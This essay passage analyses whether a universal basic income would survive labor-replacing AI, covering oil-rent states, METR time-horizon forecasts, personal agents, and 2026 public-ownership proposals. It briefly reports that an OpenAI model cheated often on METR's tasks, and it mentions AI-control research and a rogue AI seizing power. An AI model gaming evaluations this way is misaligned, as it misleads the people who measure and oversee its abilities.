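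People in all three places could vote, although Iran's authorities decide who may run, and most households had income from work. Few of them needed the payment to survive, so they had less reason to fight for it. People who lived entirely on a UBI would probably care more about its size than about any other political question, which would protect the payment for as long as their votes still counted. These cases therefore don't show that a UBI would fare even worse once its recipients had no jobs to bargain with.

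The size of a payment may also affect whether it prevents conflict. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, found that distributing a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, while distributing a small share can trigger it. Direct payments to people prevented conflict more effectively than grants to local governments. A ruler trying to keep the public quiet for as little money as possible would therefore risk spending too little.

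### Paying people and taxing them back

The economist Shantayanan Devarajan and his co-authors think cash could give people more control over an oil-rich government. In Brookings' *Two reasons why rentier states would adopt universal basic income*, they propose paying oil revenue directly to citizens and then taxing some of it back.

Suppose a government earns $1,000 of oil revenue per person and spends $600 of it on clinics that never have any medicine. People cannot tell whether the money ran out or someone stole it. If the government instead paid each person the $1,000 and collected $600 in tax, they would know how much money there was and want to know where their $600 went.

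One objection is that officials who steal oil money would never agree to this. Devarajan replies that closer scrutiny makes public services cheaper to provide, and leaders could keep part of the savings. He also argues that much of the theft happens lower down, where the central government cannot see it. In Chad, 99 percent of health spending other than wages was lost before it reached its intended use. Devarajan admits that leaders do not gain in the simple version of his model, but says they could if their preferences were different.

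His other reply concerns a government whose oil revenue can't cover a large, risky project. The government offers citizens a basic income, taxes their total income, and agrees to an audit if the project fails. The citizens pay for the audit and get part of their taxes back if it uncovers cheating. If enough tax is at stake, they have good reason to pay for the audit, which gives the government an incentive to stay honest. Because citizens know this, they are willing to pay the tax.

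This bargain would be hard to repeat with labor-replacing AI because it depends on citizens having other income that the government wants to tax. If a UBI were their only income, taxing it would just return some of the government's own money, which it could keep by paying less. People would still learn how much revenue there was, which is useful in a democracy. But they would have no other money to offer in exchange for honesty, and they would need independent courts to enforce any audit.

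### The warning sign in government revenue

Drago and Laine treat a rising share of government revenue from corporate taxes as the sign that the curse is taking hold. Drago put that share at 6.5 percent in the United States, compared with the OECD average of 11.5 percent in 2022.

A low figure could be falsely reassuring in the United States, where companies can deduct the full cost of much new equipment in the year they buy it. An AI company that spends heavily on data centers may owe little tax while it builds the systems that will replace workers. A falling share of revenue from wages would be a more direct sign of trouble.

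Wages have not collapsed so far. US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and payrolls shrank by 6,000 that month. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, fewer than US employers lay off for all reasons in a typical week. Layoff counts exclude jobs that companies never fill, and Drago and Laine expect replacement to begin with a freeze on entry-level hiring. But individual income and payroll taxes still bring in more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, so the government has a strong financial interest in keeping its people at work.

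## Alternatives to relying on a basic income

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine want governments to keep their interest in people's work for as long as possible, and they want ordinary people to own part of the AI economy before that interest fades. Their program has three parts, called avert, diffuse and democratize, which they arrived at by working backwards. People need institutions that answer to them (democratize), but such institutions will not last if nobody powerful needs people. AI therefore has to spread widely enough for many people to stay useful and own some of it (diffuse). But powerful technology in many hands is dangerous, and fear of it would give governments a reason to take it back, so the dangers have to be dealt with first (avert).

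In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine trust technology more than legislation, based on a historical example from a 2024 paper, *Anarchy as Architect*. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite in chariots could carry the best weapons. Iron was common enough to arm whole armies of foot soldiers, and as it spread, power spread too and economic inequality fell. Drago and Laine conclude that people can change who holds power by choosing which technologies to build. But armies adopted iron because it won battles, not to share power, so the example gives hope only for technologies that both spread power and outperform the alternatives.

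### Averting catastrophe without locking AI away

To avert catastrophe, Drago and Laine propose that governments fund defenses on the model of Operation Warp Speed, the US program that sped Covid vaccines into use. Sellers of synthetic DNA would have to check who their customers are. Cities would test sewage for fast-spreading germs, and ultraviolet lamps in ventilation systems would kill germs in the air. Programmers would use AI to rewrite old, insecure software. Researchers would work on "AI control", which means keeping even a misaligned AI from doing harm. These defenses would be layered so that no single one has to be perfect.

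Drago and Laine expect governments to put AI under one authority after a bad enough accident or attack. They cite Robert Higgs's *Crisis and Leviathan* for the view that governments tend to keep the powers they gain in a crisis. This bears indirectly on basic income, because whoever ran that authority would control the economy's main source of income and nobody would be able to bargain with it. For these reasons, they object to the campaign group PauseAI's proposal for a global body to decide when developers may train all but the smallest models, and to Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan for a single government AI project.

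Defenses like these take years to build, while anyone can download an open model in a day and no one can recall it. On rogue AI, Drago and Laine argue that a system trying to seize power would find it harder if everyone else had capable AI too, but they admit that this fails if an AI can improve itself very quickly. That possibility looks more pressing than it did in 2025. A November 2026 study by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

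The answer does not carry over to pandemics. A thousand careful laboratories with good AI cannot undo the harm from one that releases a virus. But hardly anyone earns a living by designing viruses, so developers could withhold that one skill from open models and still diffuse AI widely, with almost no loss of leverage for ordinary people.

### Keeping people useful for longer

The first stage of diffusion is building AI tools that make workers more productive and leave them in charge. In 2025 Drago and Laine's favorite example was Cursor, a coding tool that the programmer directs. They also want better interfaces, simple ways for a small business to train a model on its own know-how, and prices that individuals can afford. A $20,000-a-year system is a bargain for a company replacing an employee, but few employees could buy one. Open models help by forcing prices down.

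Workers with such tools still pay taxes and can still threaten to quit. The longer that lasts, the more time they have to save, start businesses and buy shares, and the more time voters have to notice what is happening. Drago and Laine particularly fear a society that becomes aware of full automation and goes through it within one election cycle.

The imaginary office of 2030, where keeping a person involved only made the work worse, shows the weakness of this plan. Drago and Laine acknowledge it: "we don't pretend that human augmentation can be an infinitely durable fix". They also expect AI tools to widen the gap between the most talented people and everyone else. They write that this will make redistribution more important, along with a culture of noblesse oblige, the idea that rank carries duties. Needing such a culture fits poorly with the program's aim of freeing people from the goodwill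 of the rich.

How long augmentation lasts therefore matters a great deal. Drago and Laine based their estimate on METR's "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In April 2025 they wrote that, on current trends, it would take almost seven years, until early 2032, before models could handle month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability. They thought breakthroughs would probably bring the date forward.

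The trend has since become much steeper. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on METR's data as of October 2026, puts the doubling time at about 129 days. The longest 80 percent horizon in that data is about 3.1 hours, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 6.7 hours, for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Reaching a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, would take nearly six more doublings, or about two years at the current pace, which means spring 2028. Counting every hour in a calendar month would move the date to early 2029. This shortens Drago and Laine's seven years to between three and four.

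This projection extends well beyond what METR can measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR (2026) also found that other reasonable ways of fitting the curve could as much as double the 80 percent horizons of recent models, which would make the projected date about four months earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that its 50 percent horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the cheating.

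Drago and Laine's other expectation has held up better. They thought AI would take longer to master vague work that depends on context, whereas METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a computer can grade. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that call for judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reported. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. Programmers probably have less time than Drago and Laine hoped. People whose work depends on judgment may have more, but nobody has a trend line for such work.

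### An agent for every person

In the second stage of diffusion, people would increasingly earn their living from AI that works on their behalf. Everyone would have an agent trained closely on their values, knowledge and taste. A bookkeeper's agent, for example, would manage clients' accounts, ask the bookkeeper about unusual cases, and pay the fees to the bookkeeper. The state would tax the bookkeeper's income but not the agent's activities, so it would still have a reason to want bookkeepers to prosper.

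Drago's company, Workshop Labs, built an early piece of this, a product called Garden. It learns from a user's emails, documents and calendar, picks up the user's style, and points out what the user should be thinking about. Such a product advises its owner but is far from earning the owner a living. Workshop Labs has since joined Thinking Machines, a larger AI company with similar aims.

Thinking Machines' *The Future Worth Building Is Human* makes the best case that these agents would still need their owners. Chess and mathematics have fixed goals and no hidden information, so AI can advance quickly in them without people. A shopkeeper, however, relies on unwritten local knowledge that changes every day. Even Toyota, an expert in factory automation, brought skilled craftsmen back onto the line in 2014 because someone had to know the work well enough to teach the machines.

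An agent that works beside a shopkeeper sees the same customers and sales, and can learn the same lessons from them. The better it imitates the shopkeeper's judgment, the less often it has to ask for guidance. The agent's earnings are also uncertain. If other people's agents can do the bookkeeping equally well, and a large company can run thousands of copies, competition will push the fee for this work down toward the cost of the computing. Most of the money would then go to whoever owns the computers.

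Drago and Laine see part of this problem, since they hope every home will eventually have a GPU, the kind of chip that runs AI. That is some way off. The open model that Thinking Machines released in July 2026, described in *Inkling* (2026), is free to download and customize. But it has 975 billion parameters, and even a heavily compressed copy would need about 500 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary home computer has.

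The tax on the person also has a weakness. It gives the government a stake in people's prosperity only because the law sends the agent's earnings through a person. The government could collect the same money by leaving the person out and taxing the agent's work directly.

To keep people at the top of the economy, Drago and Laine would ban AI systems from owning assets or shares, serving as senior executives or sitting on boards. The ban would be easy to pass now, while few companies want AI systems to do any of these things. It would guarantee that everything had a human owner, but one person could still own a million agents, and a human board could still approve whatever its AI recommended.

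### Democracy and the backstop

Democratizing means making governments more responsive while voters still have leverage. Drago and Laine recommend campaign finance reform, stronger laws against corruption, and faster courts and legislatures, because a president or prime minister with AI could otherwise act before anyone could object. AI could also help democracy by tracing which companies lobbied for a bill and what they wanted changed, or by showing politicians in detail what voters thought about it.

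Drago and Laine also want governments to prepare to redistribute wealth in case many people come to have no immediate economic value. One option is a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) that holds stakes in highly automated companies and must pay a set percentage directly to citizens. Another is a constitutional duty to meet everyone's basic needs.

A fund that pays every citizen cash is a basic income with a different source of money. Drago and Laine add a requirement to pay. Alaska's dividend formula was also a requirement, but the legislature stopped following it. Under a constitutional duty, a court would have to decide how much food, housing and medicine is enough.

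### Income or ownership

In *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026), Trammell and Ho compare the main proposals by how much control they give citizens over the capital that produces the income. UBI gives less control than any other proposal except private charity. "Universal basic capital" gives people their own assets, such as shares in AI companies. The table's final column shows how a hostile government could end each arrangement.

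| Arrangement | What citizens control | How a government could end it |
|---|---|---|
| UBI | Their votes for the politicians who tax and regulate companies | Stop paying, or let inflation shrink the payment |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The same votes, plus the state's power as a shareholder | Keep the returns |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares, with dividends and perhaps votes | Tax the dividends away, or seize the shares |
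| Universal basic capital with "kill switches" | Machines that they can shut down themselves | Seize or disable the switches |

The ranking is not strict, because a public fund that votes a large block of shares may influence a company more than millions of small shareholders who never vote. But shares have a practical advantage over any tax-funded payment. A country that taxed its AI companies heavily to pay for a UBI might drive them abroad, while shareholders receive dividends wherever the companies move.

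Shareholders still need courts and registries to recognize what they own, and a government that could stop a UBI could also tax dividends at 100 percent. Ownership might nonetheless last longer than a UBI, partly because taking property requires a deliberate act, whereas Iran's government wiped out most of its cash payment by doing nothing. Dividends can also grow with profits without a new vote in parliament. And because small shareholders hold the same kind of right as rich ones, a government that seized their shares would alarm the rich, who have much more influence.

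That protection is limited, because a government can write a tax that falls only on small holdings, and large owners are not always safe either. Drago and Laine point to Russia, where a few oligarchs took over much of the economy during the rapid privatization of the 1990s. They and President Yeltsin came to depend on each other, but Putin later freed himself from their influence. Ordinary shareholders would have had no chance of holding on to their power when billionaires could not.

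Trammell and Ho think the case against UBI may be too fatalistic. Each rich person pays taxes partly because the others would punish cheating, and the others' taxes fund the courts that do so. This kind of arrangement could indefinitely support people who do no work. Property depends on the same kind of mutual enforcement, so owning assets is safer than receiving payments, but only in degree.

Kill switches are the exception, because they would restore something like the power to strike. If the owners of robots could turn them off, a government or company that stopped sharing the proceeds would suffer immediately. Trammell and Ho use the idea mainly to show how far control could go, and they warn that building ways to destroy critical infrastructure into it would carry immense risks. The switches would also have to be out of reach of whoever controlled the police and the army.

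People might also sell the shares they were given. In 1992 Russia began giving its citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies, and many people sold theirs cheaply because they needed cash immediately. Trammell and Ho note that a government could limit such sales, just as it could stop people from borrowing against a future UBI. It could also pay cash and let people buy shares if they wanted them, but many might save too little, and a society in which a few people own all the machines is dangerous for everyone else too. A share that nobody can sell works much like a UBI, except that its value depends on the company's profits rather than on the legislature.

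### Acting before wages collapse

In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* (2025), which Drago and Laine cite, Huang and Manning argue for "predistribution", which means spreading skills and income-earning assets before inequality sets in. They worry that the political will for a large UBI may appear only after the labor market has collapsed, when the people who need it have little power to insist on a decent amount. They make the same complaint about the Windfall Clause, a proposed pledge by AI companies to share extreme profits. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* likewise objects that the clause takes effect only after AI has concentrated wealth.

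Huang and Manning's main precedent is the GI Bill of 1944, which gave American veterans access to education, home loans and business loans. The houses were still making families richer generations later. The education was valuable because employers wanted educated workers, and labor-replacing AI would change that. If Drago and Laine are right about AI, shares and computing power would be much more useful to people than a degree.

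The most useful suggestion in *The Intelligence Curse* is that governments ask companies for shares in return for approving automation. For example, a trucking company that wants approval for driverless trucks could hand over shares, some of which would go to the drivers it was replacing. The government would be bargaining while the company still needed its approval.

Huang and Manning also concede that a UBI could count as predistribution if it came early enough for people to invest in technology and skills. Much of the advantage they claim for assets therefore comes from acting early. A basic income that began while workers could still strike might well be more secure than shares a government handed out after wages had collapsed.

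### The 2026 proposals

Public ownership of AI companies became a serious subject in American politics in 2026. On 2 June, Senator Bernie Sanders announced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argued that because AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, its wealth should benefit humanity. Fortune (2026) reported that the bill would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, which they would pay in shares. The government would also receive votes and an equal share of board seats, which it could use to block decisions that hurt citizens.

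Sam Altman had been promoting a milder version since 2025. In April 2026 OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* proposed a Public Wealth Fund. AI companies would donate shares to the government, according to Quartz, and the fund would pay the returns directly to American citizens. PYMNTS compared these payments to Alaska's dividend. By June the Trump administration was discussing stakes in the leading AI companies.

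OpenAI's fund would start out as a concession from the people who own AI, because donors would decide how much to give. Sanders's tax would avoid this, but it would give the federal government half of the most powerful companies in the country. That is close to the centralization that Drago and Laine want to avoid, and the government would profit whenever those companies replaced workers. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, called the plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalization, as Ma (2026) reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) praises both of Sanders's goals, democratic control and shared wealth, but recommends a different way to reach them.

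If the government gave the shares to individual citizens, it would have less power over the companies, but people could sell their shares. A fund with a fixed payout and limited voting rights would avoid both problems, but would give citizens less control. Either fund would pay only Americans, leaving the problem of non-citizens unsolved.
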